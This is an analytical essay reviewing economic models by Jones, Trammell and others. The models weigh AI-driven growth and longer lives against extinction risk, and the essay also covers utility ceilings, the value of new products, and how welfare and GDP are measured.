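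Discounting cancels out in the first of Jones's two models. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare can switch on an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everybody. When she switches it off, consumption stays where it is forever. One more year of AI is worth having as long as

g ≥ δ × v(c)

where g is growth and δ is the yearly risk. At the start, another year raises consumption by 10% and costs a 1% chance of losing lives worth six times consumption, which is 6%, so the planner goes ahead. As people get richer, v rises, because each dollar matters less and life matters as much as ever. She stops when v reaches g/δ, which is 10.

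With γ = 1, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must increase 55-fold for v to reach 10. The planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption has risen by a factor of only 1.57. The planner then switches the AI off after four and a half years and accepts a 4% chance that everyone dies. Average consumption ends up at $2.2 million a year with γ = 1 and $63,000 with γ = 2.

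Jones says he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. If the risk were 2% a year instead of 1%, the planner would never switch the AI on, whether γ were 1, 2 or 3, because the first year would already bring a loss of 12% and a gain of only 10%. So the 55-fold result depends as much on his choice of δ as on γ.

### Ordinary growth as the alternative

The first model exaggerates the benefits of AI because it leaves out all other growth. Jones's second model includes that growth, so it counts only what AI would add. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year forever. With AI, it either grows by 10% a year forever or becomes infinite immediately. The planner decides once, and the whole risk of extinction comes at the start.

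For γ = 2 the sums are short. Consumption of e^(gt) gives a utility of 7 − e^(−gt) in year t. Jones discounts the future by 2% a year, half of which allows for people dying, and adding up all future years gives

W(g) = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g)

With ordinary growth of 2%, this comes to 350 − 25, or 325. With 10% growth it is about 342, and with infinite consumption it is 350. At 10% growth, the planner accepts a risk of extinction as long as the chance of survival times 342 is at least 325, so the cutoff is 4.9%. For infinite consumption the cutoff is 7.1%, half the one-in-seven risk a person would accept if the alternative were no growth. The cutoffs are this low because ordinary growth would move people toward the ceiling anyway, and AI would only speed that up.

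| γ | Risk cutoff, 10% growth | Equivalent gain in welfare | Risk cutoff, infinite consumption | Equivalent gain in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 54% | 93% | 15 times as good |
| 1.5 | 10% | 11% | 17% | 20% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Jones reports the cutoffs for γ of 1.01, 2 and 3, and the row for 1.5 follows from the same equations. He told SIEPR that growth of 10% a year "would be just as good as a singularity". That is an exaggeration when γ = 2, since 10% growth provides two thirds of what infinite consumption would, and it is false when γ is close to 1.

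Here the discount rate does matter, because growth improves distant years more than near ones. Giving more weight to the far future weakens the case for AI. When Jones cut the total discount rate from 2% to 0.55% a year, the extinction-risk cutoff for infinite consumption fell from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ = 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with γ = 3. Generations in the far future would be rich even without AI, so it would add little to their lives, but extinction would prevent them from living at all. All these cutoffs assume that AI does nothing for health. If AI also halves death rates, they rise to between 25% and 30% for γ of 2 or 3.

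In a post, Tom Houlden (2024) also added ordinary growth to the first model. He let the economy grow by 2% a year whenever the AI was off, and spread the risk of extinction over the years it ran. With γ at 1.01, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15. The 55-fold rise in consumption, Jones's most quoted result, thus depends partly on assuming that an economy without AI doesn't grow.

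Houlden then let the planner pause before deploying AI, and assumed that each year of waiting would make it 10 or 20% less dangerous. In his original results, a pause was worthwhile only when marginal utility fell slowly or the planner discounted the future very little. He corrected these results in August 2025, reporting that his code had stopped at solutions that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pauses were worthwhile in more cases.

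With γ = 2, growth of 30% and a yearly risk of 1%, the planner would run the AI for about five years, raise utility by 13% and accept a total risk of about 5%. If a one-year pause cut that total risk by a tenth, it would raise the chance of survival by half a percentage point. At a discount rate of 2%, putting off the 13% gain for a year would lower utility by only about a quarter of a percent. Jones's ceiling on utility is therefore a reason to wait even when the risk is below his cutoffs, because little is lost by delaying consumption that adds little to utility.

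### How fast does marginal utility fall?

The results so far depend on γ, which economists have tried to measure in several ways. Some look at saving, since a person whose marginal utility falls fast has little reason to save for a future in which she expects to be richer. Others look at how much people pay to avoid financial risks, or at how their spending on food changes with income. Another approach uses income taxes and assumes that governments set the rates so that every taxpayer gives up the same amount of utility. Surveys of life satisfaction give an estimate close to 1 if people use the scale consistently.

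Pooled results from many such studies put γ at about 1.5 or 1.6 on average, with a margin of error from roughly 1.2 to 2. This supports Jones over anyone who assumes γ = 1 and implies a ceiling, but not necessarily a close one. In his second model, the cutoff for infinite consumption is 38% at γ = 1.2 and 7% at γ = 2, which correspond to welfare gains of about 60% and 8%. Jones reports results for γ of almost exactly 1, and for 2 and 3, so his table omits the values around 1.5 that the evidence best supports. At 1.5, the welfare gain is 20%, well over twice the gain at 2 but still tiny beside an infinite rise in consumption.

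These averages also pool answers to different questions. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* asked people to make hypothetical choices about gambles, spending now or later, and giving to others, and estimated a separate γ for each kind of choice. The medians ranged from 0.6 to 13.2, with γ highest for giving and next highest for gambles. In Jones's formula, a γ of 0.6 puts no ceiling on the gains from consumption, while a γ of 13.2 means unlimited consumption would improve a year of life by about 1.4%.

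CRRA uses one number, γ, for all of these purposes. A planner needs to know how much better a year of life becomes as consumption rises, and a person's willingness to bet on stocks or save for retirement is at best indirect evidence of that. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use CRRA with four values of γ between 0.7 and 2, but warn that willingness to shift consumption over time may have little to do with willingness to risk extinction. ("p(doom)" is the probability that AI will destroy humanity.) They prefer values above 1, but worry that if a few company heads or politicians with an unusual taste for risk choose for everyone, the choice may look like that of someone with γ of 1 or less.

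### Checking the formula at other incomes

Jones fixes his curve at one point, the average American today, and γ determines its shape everywhere else. One way to test that shape is to check what it implies for people who are poorer or richer.

The result depends on the gap in utility between death and life today, which v determines, and not on counting death as zero. With γ = 2, the ceiling would be a third above today's utility if a year of life were worth three years of consumption instead of six, and a twelfth above if it were worth twelve. Estimates of the value of life come from small risks, and people may not think about large ones in the same way. Few people who would accept $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 chance of death would accept $5 million for a one-in-two chance.

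The harder problem is at low incomes. With γ = 2, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/c, which falls to zero when consumption is a seventh of today's American average, or about $5,700 a year. The formula implies that anyone who consumes less would be better off dead, but more than half of the people in the world do, and they plainly want to go on living. In 1870, American GDP per person was an eighteenth of what it is now, which gives a year of life a utility of about minus 11. With γ = 3 the threshold is $11,100, which the average American passed only around 1960. With γ = 1.5 it is $2,500, still more than people in the poorest countries have, and with γ = 1 it is about $100, which nobody could live on for a year.

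A curve with γ = 2 already gives absurd results at a seventh of the income where Jones fixed it, which is a reason to doubt it at seven times that income too. He uses it to value consumption 55 times today's, and even infinite consumption. He could fairly reply that he built the model for people in rich countries who are deciding whether to get richer, so its implications for 1870 don't matter, but he would still need a separate reason to trust the formula at high incomes. His remark that poor people would be more willing than rich ones to gamble on AI is probably true, but the formula is weak support for it, because with γ of 2 or 3 it can't describe the poor people he has in mind.

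Richer people provide a second test. Jones's formulas imply that when consumption rises by 1%, the dollar value of a year of life rises by γ + 1/v percent, which is about 1.2% if γ = 1 and 2.2% if γ = 2. With γ = 2, someone who consumes $400,000 a year would value a year of her life at 69 years of that consumption. She would pay about $110,000 a year to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, roughly the average American's annual risk of dying in a road accident. With γ = 1, she would pay about $13,000. Few people who spend $400,000 a year act as though avoiding the risk of a fatal road accident were worth more than a quarter of that.

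Studies of how the value of life changes with income mostly agree with the lower figure. The US Department of Transportation assumes that the value of life rises 1% for each 1% rise in income. The economists Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn, who studied American wages between 1940 and 1980, found a rise of 1.5% to 1.7%. Under Jones's formula, these figures imply a γ between about 0.8 and 1.5. On that evidence, the ceiling is well above the one implied by γ = 2, if there is a ceiling at all.

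Some later models have put the zero in a stranger place. Growiec and Prettner count utility from a bare minimum of consumption below which people die, and they get far lower cutoffs than Jones. If AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30% a year and the discount rate is 3%, their planner accepts a 45% risk of extinction with γ = 1, but only 0.28% with γ = 1.5 and about 0.001% with γ = 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table has the fraction 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

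Those cutoffs require average consumption today to be about 47,000 times the minimum, which puts the minimum at around a dollar a year. A year of life would then be worth more than 400 years of consumption with γ = 1.5, and about 47,000 years of consumption, or roughly $2 billion, with γ = 2. No one pays anything like that for safety. Nearly all of the difference between these cutoffs and Jones's comes from where the minimum is set, so they are weaker evidence than they seem for his view that consumption adds little. Jones's own cutoffs are much better grounded because he starts from what people pay to avoid risk.

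How a model treats population can matter as much as how it treats consumption. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a 2024 blog post by harsimony, presents a variant of Jones's infinite-consumption case in which AI speeds up population growth from 1 to 2% a year. The acceptable risk of extinction ranges from 8 to 52%, depending on how much the planner values larger populations. That variation doesn't depend on how much people enjoy consuming more, so a high acceptable risk in this type of model need not mean that extra consumption is worth a lot.

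### Beyond any income people have had

These tests count against γ = 2 at incomes people have actually had, but they don't show that γ = 1 is right at incomes nobody has had. If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption has infinite utility, so the planner should accept any risk of extinction short of certainty to get it. Jones calls this unappealing, and it is one reason he prefers values above 1.

The argument is reasonable, but it relies on an intuition about a choice that no one will face. Consumption will never be infinite, and a γ of 1 has less extreme implications for large finite amounts. If the alternative were no growth, it would justify a 70% risk of death in exchange for consumption a million times today's. Most people would still find that gamble shocking, but it is hard to say whether they would refuse it because such riches would add little to their lives or because they can't imagine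 what anyone would do with $40 billion a year.

Utility could also behave as if γ were about 1 at incomes from Nigeria's to Switzerland's and still level off at some much higher income. The evidence from surveys and the value of life would be the same, and nobody could tell from people's present choices whether the ceiling was 20% or 200% above today's utility. Jones gets a definite answer by assuming that γ is the same at every income. That assumption makes the model easy to solve and was a sensible first step in 2023, but the whole result about unlimited consumption depends on it.

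A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* went further, arguing that the link between wealth and welfare among people today can't be carried over to a world after a singularity. That world might include digital people who copy and modify themselves and might not have diminishing returns to wealth as humans do. This is speculative, but so is the infinite consumption that Jones models, so the objection is hard to dismiss on those grounds. The commenter also thought that Jones had badly underestimated the harm of extinction by ignoring how much future it would destroy. If so, the risks worth taking would be smaller than he calculated, but that would not make consumption worth any less to the people who survived.

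A simpler version of the objection doesn't depend on digital people. Jones measures consumption as a single quantity, so the ceiling in his model stays the same however much growth changes what people can buy. Trammell objects that new products may raise the ceiling.

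## 2023 to 2026: can new products keep raising welfare?

In his talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell responds to the utility ceiling by imagining a society, the Golden Horde, whose only good is the horse. Its people ride their horses, drink the milk and use the skins. Ten horses are better than five, but each extra horse adds less than the one before. An economist there who studied consumption and utility would find a ceiling, much as Jones does. But that ceiling is lower than the welfare of a middle-class American, who has antibiotics, central heating and a phone.

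Jones's formula does not handle this comparison well because it makes utility depend only on the amount consumed. If no number of horses is as good as an ordinary American life, the formula would have to assign the American more than infinite consumption. Trammell concludes that no single measure of consumption can cover both societies. The ceiling on utility depends on which goods exist, so a ceiling estimated from today's goods may not hold once new ones are introduced.

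Trammell argues that owning a million horses would make a man feel like Genghis Khan, and perhaps make up for his lack of medicine, only if other people had fewer. If everyone's herd grew by the same factor, a middling herdsman would still be middling, and Trammell's intuition is that a middle-class American would be better off than he would. Nobody can test that intuition, but it is hard to disagree with.

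Many economists would instead say that statisticians have overstated inflation, so consumption has grown faster than official figures show. They usually correct for this by estimating how much extra income would make up for not having the new good. Trammell objects that for some goods no amount of income would be enough, as Greenwood and Kopecky found with electricity. He accepts the correction for goods that only improve on old ones. For example, a loaf twice as big as last year's doesn't raise the ceiling on welfare, because people could already buy two loaves.

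### A ceiling that rises with the range of products

Trammell replaces the single quantity with two: total consumption C and the range of available products N. People get utility from each product separately, with the usual curvature γ, and get none from a product they don't use. If all products cost the same, people spread their spending evenly and consume C/N of each, so total utility is

U = N × [(C/N)^(1−γ) − 1] / (1−γ)

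When γ = 2, this simplifies to

U = N × (1 − N/C)

If the number of products, N, stays fixed, utility approaches a limit as consumption grows. The limit is N/(γ−1), or N when γ = 2, so doubling the number of products doubles it.

Jones's estimate that a year of life is worth six years of consumption can also calibrate this formula. With γ = 2, it implies that the average American now consumes 7 units of each product, so C/N = 7 and utility is 6/7 of the ceiling. The formula then gives these results:

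| Change from today | Gain in the utility of a year |
|---|---|
| Twice the consumption, same products | 8% |
| Unlimited consumption, same products | 17% |
| Same consumption, twice as many products | 67% |
| Twice the consumption, twice as many products | 100% |

The first two rows match Jones's results. The third row shows that doubling the range of products without raising total consumption adds four times as much welfare as unlimited consumption of today's products. If consumption and the range of products both grew by 2% a year, utility would grow by 2% a year forever.

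The formula also avoids an absurd implication of Jones's version, that if γ = 2, people with less than about $5,700 a year would be better off dead. In Trammell's version, poorer people buy fewer kinds of things instead of a uselessly small amount of everything. Below about $11,400 a year, utility falls in proportion to spending and never goes below zero. Someone on $2,000 a year has about a tenth of the average American's utility.

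This depends on new products doing things that old ones can't. Growth models have included new products since Paul Romer's work in 1990, but they usually assume that products can replace one another fairly easily. In a typical version, someone who loses half of all products can make up the loss by spending twice as much on the rest. A new product is then equivalent to a higher income and can't lift the ceiling. In Trammell's formula, the elasticity of substitution between products is 1/γ, which is below 1 whenever there is a ceiling, so no number of horses can make up for a missing antibiotic. Older products can replace some new ones but not others, so he suggests that N should count only those different enough that older ones can't replace them.

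*The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) examines models in which researchers divide their effort among a growing number of products, which slows progress on each one. Under standard assumptions, permanently cutting variety back to early modern levels would raise welfare about as much as a hundredfold rise in consumption. The paper takes this as evidence that the spread of research over more products is not the main reason growth has failed to speed up as populations grew. The result may also mean that these models undervalue variety, since few people would give up every product invented since 1700 for a hundred times as much of the rest.

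Trammell concedes to Jones that if utility depended on consumption alone, it would be very plausible that rich countries are already close to the ceiling, in which case growth could do little more for each person's welfare. They therefore disagree about how fast N is rising and whether it will keep rising.

### Estimating the range of products from interest rates

Counting products wouldn't settle this, because most of them are new versions of old ones. Trammell looks at saving instead. People who expect to be richer in the future have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will then be worth less to them, so they save only if interest makes up for it. In the standard formula, the interest rate therefore equals people's impatience, ρ, plus γ times the growth of consumption. In Trammell's model, the value of an extra dollar depends on consumption per product, so the formula becomes

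r = ρ + γ × (growth of C − growth of N)

and rearranging it gives

growth of N = growth of C − (r − ρ)/γ

Suppose that consumption grows by 2% a year, the interest rate after inflation is 2%, people discount the future by 1% a year and γ is 2. The range of products must then be growing by 1.5% a year, fast enough to double in about 47 years. With no new products, the same people would demand an interest rate of 5%.

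This would help explain an old puzzle in finance. People accept much lower returns on bonds than on stocks to avoid risk, which suggests γ is high. But they also save for a future in which they expect to be richer, which suggests γ is low. In the example, an economist who ignored new products would infer from the interest rate that γ is 0.5, although its true value is 2. Trammell wrote up the idea in 2023. According to the abstract, which Marginal Revolution published in *Growth models and new goods*, people's marginal utility falls steeply as they consume more at any one time, but new products restore it later.

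The model also implies that people should save more than standard theory recommends. If γ is 2 and a country's consumption doubles while its range of products stays the same, an extra dollar becomes worth a quarter as much. If the range of products doubles too, the dollar keeps its full value. New products therefore strengthen the case for spending now to prevent climate damage in a richer future. They also strengthen the case for redistribution today, because a dollar is still worth much more to the poor than to the rich.

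New products could also make people less careful. In Jones's model, people become more willing to pay for safety as they grow richer. But in an October 2025 interview with Epoch AI, Trammell said that sufficiently enjoyable new goods could reverse this. His extreme example is a wire to the head that gives overwhelming pleasure, which might lead people to accept a higher chance of disaster. Medical spending has usually taken a growing share of income as countries got richer, so he thinks the tendency to become more careful has been stronger so far.

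### Habit and rivalry

Two older theories explain the same saving behavior without any gain from new products. In one, which economists call keeping up with the Joneses, an extra dollar stays valuable in a richer future because everyone else will be richer too. In the other, people get used to what they have and need more to feel the same. Trammell presents new products as a third explanation but doesn't claim they are probably the answer to the finance puzzle.

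The three theories have very different implications for welfare. If new products keep the value of an extra dollar high, people are better off than their grandparents, but if habit or rivalry does, they may be working harder just to stay where they were. We can't use interest rates to tell these cases apart, because rates depend only on how the value of an extra dollar changes over time, not on how good life is overall.

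A new product can also cause rivalry. Work on TikTok by Bursztyn and colleagues showed that people may pay to use a product they wish didn't exist. They argue that people who don't own a luxury brand may lose status, just as people who stay off social media may lose touch with friends. In Trammell's formula, a new product can never hurt those who don't buy it, so it overstates the gain from products like these.

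### Measuring welfare by what people pay for safety

A measure of how good life is overall would help to separate these theories, and Trammell and Jones have tried to build one. They start from the value of a statistical life (VSL), which economists infer from the extra pay people want for dangerous work. Someone who dies loses all the utility she would have had in the rest of her life, W. The money she would give up to avoid a small risk of death therefore depends on W and on how much utility she gets from an extra dollar, u′:

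VSL = W / u′

so W = VSL × u′.

Wage data show how the VSL has changed. To find out how u′ has changed, Trammell and Jones again use interest rates. If people can earn 5% and discount the future by only 1%, they will save until they expect an extra dollar next year to be worth about 4% less than one today. The growth of u′ is therefore ρ − i, where i is the interest rate, and

growth of W = growth of the VSL + ρ − i

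The formula needs no price index and no list of goods. Anything that makes people more eager to stay alive, such as a new drug or cleaner air, counts toward the total. Trammell and Jones applied it to the United States in slides from March 2026, with ρ at 1%:

| Period | Growth of the VSL | Interest rate | Growth of lifetime utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6% | 1.5% | 10.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
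| 1960–1970 | 11.5% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4% | 4.9% | −0.5% |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

At 2.3% growth a year, lifetime utility was about seven times as high in 2024 as in 1940. Assuming instead that the VSL rises in proportion to income gives a fivefold rise. The conventional method, which applies a fixed utility function to consumption, gives only about a doubling. Trammell and Jones suggest that new and better goods have raised the ceiling on utility, which the conventional method can't capture.

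These results are evidence against pure rivalry. If people cared only about their income relative to everyone else's, the VSL would rise as fast as average income, an extra dollar would lose value at the same rate, and W would not change. Habits would also hold W down if they cancelled out the gains. A large rise in W means something made life better in a way that neither rivalry nor habits cancelled.

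But all of the rise in the table happened before 1980. Since then, by this measure, lifetime utility has fallen by about a fifth, even though Americans got personal computers, the internet and smartphones. Taken literally, the figures count against the view that digital goods have raised the ceiling.

There are good reasons not to take these results literally. The estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) up to 1980 come from Costa and Kahn and cover men aged 18 to 30, while the 2024 figure is the Department of Transportation's $13.7 million for people of all ages. When he first presented the method, Trammell doubted that anyone could learn much from joining the two. If the VSL had grown as fast as American income per person after 1980, roughly 4.4% a year in current dollars, lifetime utility would have grown by about 0.5% a year instead of falling.

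The interest rate matters just as much. Treasury bills pay low interest partly because investors like how safe and easy to sell they are, so Trammell and Jones add one percentage point to allow for this. When they assume that the VSL rises in proportion to income, the size of this addition has the following effect:

| Interest rate | Lifetime utility in 2024 (1940 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 |
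| Plus 1 point (their baseline) | 5.1 |
| Plus 2 points | 2.2 |
| Plus 3 points | 1.0 |
| Plus 4 points | 0.4 |

If the right rate is three points above the Treasury bill rate, the calculation implies that Americans have gained nothing since 1940. At four points above, it implies that lifetime utility has fallen by more than half. One or two points seems more reasonable for safe savings, but nobody can determine the right rate to within a point, and each point changes the result by a factor of more than two. Trammell and Jones call the calculation "just suggestive", according to Faster, Please!

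The baseline result is also rather hard to believe. By Ord's rule, a fivefold gain means that an American today should prefer an 80% chance of immediate death to living in the conditions of 1940. Most people who remember the 1940s would find that ridiculous. Trammell offers several other explanations for the size of the result. People may have become more afraid of death for reasons unrelated to the quality of their lives, such as losing their belief in heaven. Workers may once have underestimated the dangers of their jobs. Savers may have feared another depression that never came, so the value of a dollar fell faster than they expected. He thinks each probably explains part of the result, since none seems big enough alone.

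The method therefore gives some support to the view that welfare has risen faster than conventional estimates imply, at least up to 1980, but it can't show that new products caused the rise. It may be more useful in the future if governments measure the value of a statistical life in the same way every few years, because that value would reflect benefits from AI that GDP misses.

### How a new good can lower growth

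Real GDP did not show the gains that Trammell and Jones estimate. In his August 2026 essay, Trammell explains that he would not expect it to, because real GDP growth weights each good's growth by its share of spending. His main example has two goods, food and string quartets, each of which can provide only a limited amount of utility. Food production grows 5% a year, while the number of quartets performed, once there are any musicians, grows only 1% a year.

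Suppose the utility from c units of either good is 1 − 1/(1 + c), which can never exceed 1, and people start with 10 units of food and 1 of quartets. Food then gives 0.91 of utility, close to the maximum, while quartets give 0.5. People spend about a quarter of their money on food and the rest on quartets, so growth is 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1%, or 2%. As food gets more plentiful, its price falls and people spend a larger share of their money on quartets.

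| | Growth at the start | Growth after 50 years | Real GDP after 50 years (start = 1) | Utility at the start | Utility after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 5% | 5% | 11.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Food and quartets | 2% | 1.1% | 2.1 | 1.41 | 1.61 |

The society with quartets has as much food as the other society, and it also has music. Yet its measured economy has doubled, while the other's has grown more than elevenfold.

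If the musicians now stop playing, real GDP in the second society falls further. Both societies then have the same food and nothing else, but the one that used to have music has a much lower real GDP. Real GDP therefore depends on the path an economy took as well as on what it now produces. Economists have known this since at least the 1970s. It would not happen if everyone had the same tastes and divided their spending in the same proportions at every level of income, but a starving person and a billionaire clearly spend their money in different proportions.

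This problem differs from GDP's failure to count free apps and home cooking. Surveys of how much money people would accept to give up an app can, in principle, fill those gaps. But even perfect data on quartets would leave measured growth at 2%. Valuing everything at a base year's prices doesn't help either. Trammell points out that if someone turned the oceans into orange juice, GDP at the old prices would explode, although the world would just have a great deal of free juice.

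### Why countries with higher GDP are still better to live in

Countries with high GDP per person are better to live in, so the quartet example can look like an odd exception. Trammell therefore describes a world where GDP and welfare move together across countries and over time, but in opposite directions across possible futures.

In this world, inventors might create any number of goods. Output of the first grows by 5% a year, the second by 2.5%, the third by 1.67% and so on. If they invent n goods, long-run growth is 5/n percent, so each new good makes people better off but slows growth. At any given moment, though, richer countries are still those that can afford more of the existing goods. Recessions still hurt because people have less of everything, and later generations are still better off than earlier ones. Someone who had seen only these comparisons would conclude that faster growth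 means a better life, and would rank the possible futures in reverse order.

Newer goods don't always grow more slowly than old ones, as computer chips show. But Trammell gives two reasons why a wider range of goods might slow growth. Researchers who work on more products have less time for each. Companies also often learn to make things more cheaply by making a lot of them, which is difficult while a product is new and expensive.

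Even very fast progress on every good can be consistent with steady growth. Anyone can now read *The Canterbury Tales* online for free, but people spend the savings on new books, which are still scarce, rather than on more copies of it. In Trammell's model, every good eventually becomes free, yet real GDP grows at a constant rate because by then people have moved their spending to newer goods. He suspects that something similar explains why growth in the richest countries has been so steady.

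Horii (2025) independently reaches a related conclusion in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*. He explains steady growth in real GDP with a constant number of new goods each year, whereas earlier theories needed the quantity, quality or variety of goods to grow exponentially. If N rises by the same number each year instead of the same percentage, Trammell's ceiling keeps rising without limit, but the percentage gain in welfare shrinks each year even if real GDP keeps growing at 2%.

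### Growth after full automation

Trammell estimates how fast an economy of robots that build robots could grow by comparing robots with animals. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, so he thinks robots could multiply at least as fast. If people saved a fifth of output, growth would be millions of times faster than today's. He treats this as the natural central case for a fully automated economy, but he is very uncertain and gives even odds that peak growth would be between ten times and a trillion times today's rate.

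He also sees about a one-in-three chance that some good in fixed supply stops growth from ever getting that far. His list includes natural beaches, historical artifacts, raw materials, clear flight paths for private jets, some aspects of government and "the human touch". Unlike Jones's weak links, which are tasks that machines might one day take over, goods such as original Rembrandts can't be made by machines.

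Adding a quarter of the remaining two-thirds gives 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. By Trammell's estimate, there is an even chance that growth peaks at no more than about ten times its current rate, roughly the threshold for explosive growth. He says he is better at producing insights than at weighing them, and these odds are best read as one expert's rough guess.

If the two-good example had beaches, whose supply is fixed, instead of quartets, spending would shift toward beaches as food became abundant, and real growth would fall toward zero. Governments could make GDP grow explosively again by banning beach rentals, since people would have to spend their money on things that machines can make. That growth would mean little, because everyone would be worse off. Limits on raw materials are more serious because they restrict how much an economy can produce.

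In this example, people spend a growing share of their money on beaches because they already get nearly all the benefit they can from everything else. So if fixed-supply goods ever did hold back growth, people would probably be living very well, but more of the other goods would add little to their lives. Jones would then be right to be pessimistic about that economy until somebody invented something new.

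Some evidence suggests that the human touch is a good in fixed supply. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas described an experiment with art prints. People offered much more for a single print by a human artist than for one by AI. When they heard that there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human artist's print but about the same for the AI print. Buyers seem to have been paying partly for a connection to one person, and machines can't produce more of that.

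### New goods that arrive with automation

Trammell (2025), *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, argues that GDP growth could slow even if machines could make everything. In its example, the economy grows by 2% a year until an advance in AI automates production and makes a second good possible. Output then grows by 30% a year for 14 years. All the extra capacity goes into the new good, which ends up accounting for 66 of every 67 dollars spent. After that, progress on the new good stops, while output of the old one doubles every year. Because the old good is only 1/67 of spending, measured growth is 100%/67, or 1.5%. Without the new good, growth would have been 100%, but everyone is much better off with it.

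The physicist Jess Riedel objected that this was just Baumol's cost disease, the tendency for slow-improving sectors to take up a growing share of people's spending. He showed that the same slowdown happens if the second good was always available but people didn't want it until they were richer. He thinks the slowdown depends on what people want, so past experience should be a decent guide to how they will spend the gains from AI.

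Trammell agreed that the mechanism was basically Baumol's. But he expects advanced AI to change what people can make as well as how fast they can make it, while output rises by several orders of magnitude. After 25 years of 30% growth, consumption would be about 700 times today's. Nobody has seen how people with such incomes divide their money between more goods and better goods, so Riedel's confidence in past experience looks misplaced at that level of consumption. Riedel is probably right about the first few decades, though. Trammell would be surprised if the slowing effect of new goods alone outweighed the general acceleration, and he adds that new goods could also speed growth up.

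In the same discussion, Karthik Tadepalli suggested that AI's new goods could differ from earlier ones. New goods have usually needed a lot of human labor, he said, so they improved slowly at first and kept wages up. If machines can make AI's new goods from the start, output of those goods need not stall. Trammell replied that growth can stay modest even when every good is improving faster and faster, as in his example of books.

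### Will AI create new kinds of goods?

Welfare depends on whether AI's products do something existing ones can't, and the evidence for that is mixed. In the interview with Patel, Trammell imagined a Mongolian economist long ago who knew about horses, yogurt and yurts and was trying to forecast the effects of automation. The economist might have predicted that once people had plenty of these goods, they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found thousands of other things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed tiny. Trammell thinks this will most likely happen again, though he accepts that it could go either way.

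Recent invention gives less reason for confidence. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell cited the economist James Bessen, who argues that research has increasingly gone into replacing existing products instead of adding new ones. Trammell said that if Amazon had never existed, shoppers might have used Walmart and lost almost nothing, yet the founders would still have had every reason to spend billions on beating their rivals. He isn't sure that Bessen is entirely right, but the pattern fits what Demirer and colleagues found in app marketplaces, where AI helped developers make more apps without any increase in total use. An AI that made companies better at taking customers from one another could produce many new products while leaving N almost unchanged.

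The market for computing suggests more demand for new things. Moore's law is usually described as making chips cheaper, but Trammell jokes that it also means the value of a computation halves every 18 months, because people run out of uses for it. Patel notes that Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, now costs more to rent than it did three years ago, although newer chips are much better. New uses for computing seem to be appearing faster than the supply of chips is growing. But the customers are mostly companies, many of them racing to build better AI, so high rents are evidence that firms expect to earn money, not necessarily that people's lives will improve.

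Trammell's formula also leaves out time. It adds up the utility from each product as if using one took no time away from the others. But people have only 24 hours in a day, however many films, games and AI companions they have, so new entertainment raises welfare only to the extent that it is better than what it replaces. Medicine is less limited by time, because a vaccine takes a few minutes and works for years, and a treatment that keeps someone alive gives her more time to enjoy everything else.

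## 2024 to 2026: longer and healthier lives as the main benefit

Jones's model limits how good a year of life can be, but not how many years a person can live. With γ = 2, unlimited consumption raises the utility of a year from 6 units to 7, so a person with 40 years left would gain 40 units. She would gain as much from less than seven extra years at her current level of consumption. Those years come at the end of her life, so she would need more than seven if she cared less about the distant future, but the comparison explains why an economist can expect little from extra consumption and a great deal from better medicine.

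### Why an extra year keeps its value

Hall and Jones (2007) used this idea, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, to explain why rich countries spend a growing share of their income on health care. As people consume more in a given year, each addition is worth less to them. But another year of life brings "the same new flow of utility" as the years added before it, according to an earlier version of the paper, *The Value of Life and Health Spending*. People who are getting richer therefore sensibly choose more health care over "a third car, yet another television". Hall and Jones projected that the optimal share of spending on health would probably pass 30% by the middle of this century.

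Jones reported in a 2013 research summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research that health spending had risen as a share of GDP in every rich country with data. That fits the theory, although rising prices for the same care could produce a similar pattern.

Faster growth also makes each added year of life worth more money, because richer people value a year more highly. If consumption doubles from $40,000 a year, Jones's formula raises the value of a year of life from about $240,000 to about $535,000. This calculation uses γ = 1, which fits the wage evidence better than γ = 2.

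Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel, economists at the University of Chicago, estimated in *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2005) that the rise in life expectancy over the twentieth century was worth over $1.2 million to each American. Between 1970 and 2000, the gains were worth about $3.2 trillion a year, or roughly half of average GDP, and GDP did not include them. Progress against heart disease produced nearly half of that amount.

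Econlib (2005) quotes their estimate that a cure for cancer would be worth about $50 trillion to present and future Americans, nearly four times the country's GDP at the time. All these totals are scaled up from what people pay to avoid small risks of death, so any error in the value of a statistical life carries over to them.

### Longer life in Jones's model

If faster growth is AI's only benefit, the planner in Jones's second model accepts only a small risk of extinction. Jones then supposes that AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year. He reports the first and last rows of this table, and the middle row follows from his equations.

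| What AI does | Risk cutoff, γ = 2 | Risk cutoff, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Raises growth from 2% to 10% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Halves the death rate, growth stays at 2% | 26% | 25% |
| Both | 29.0% | 26.5% |

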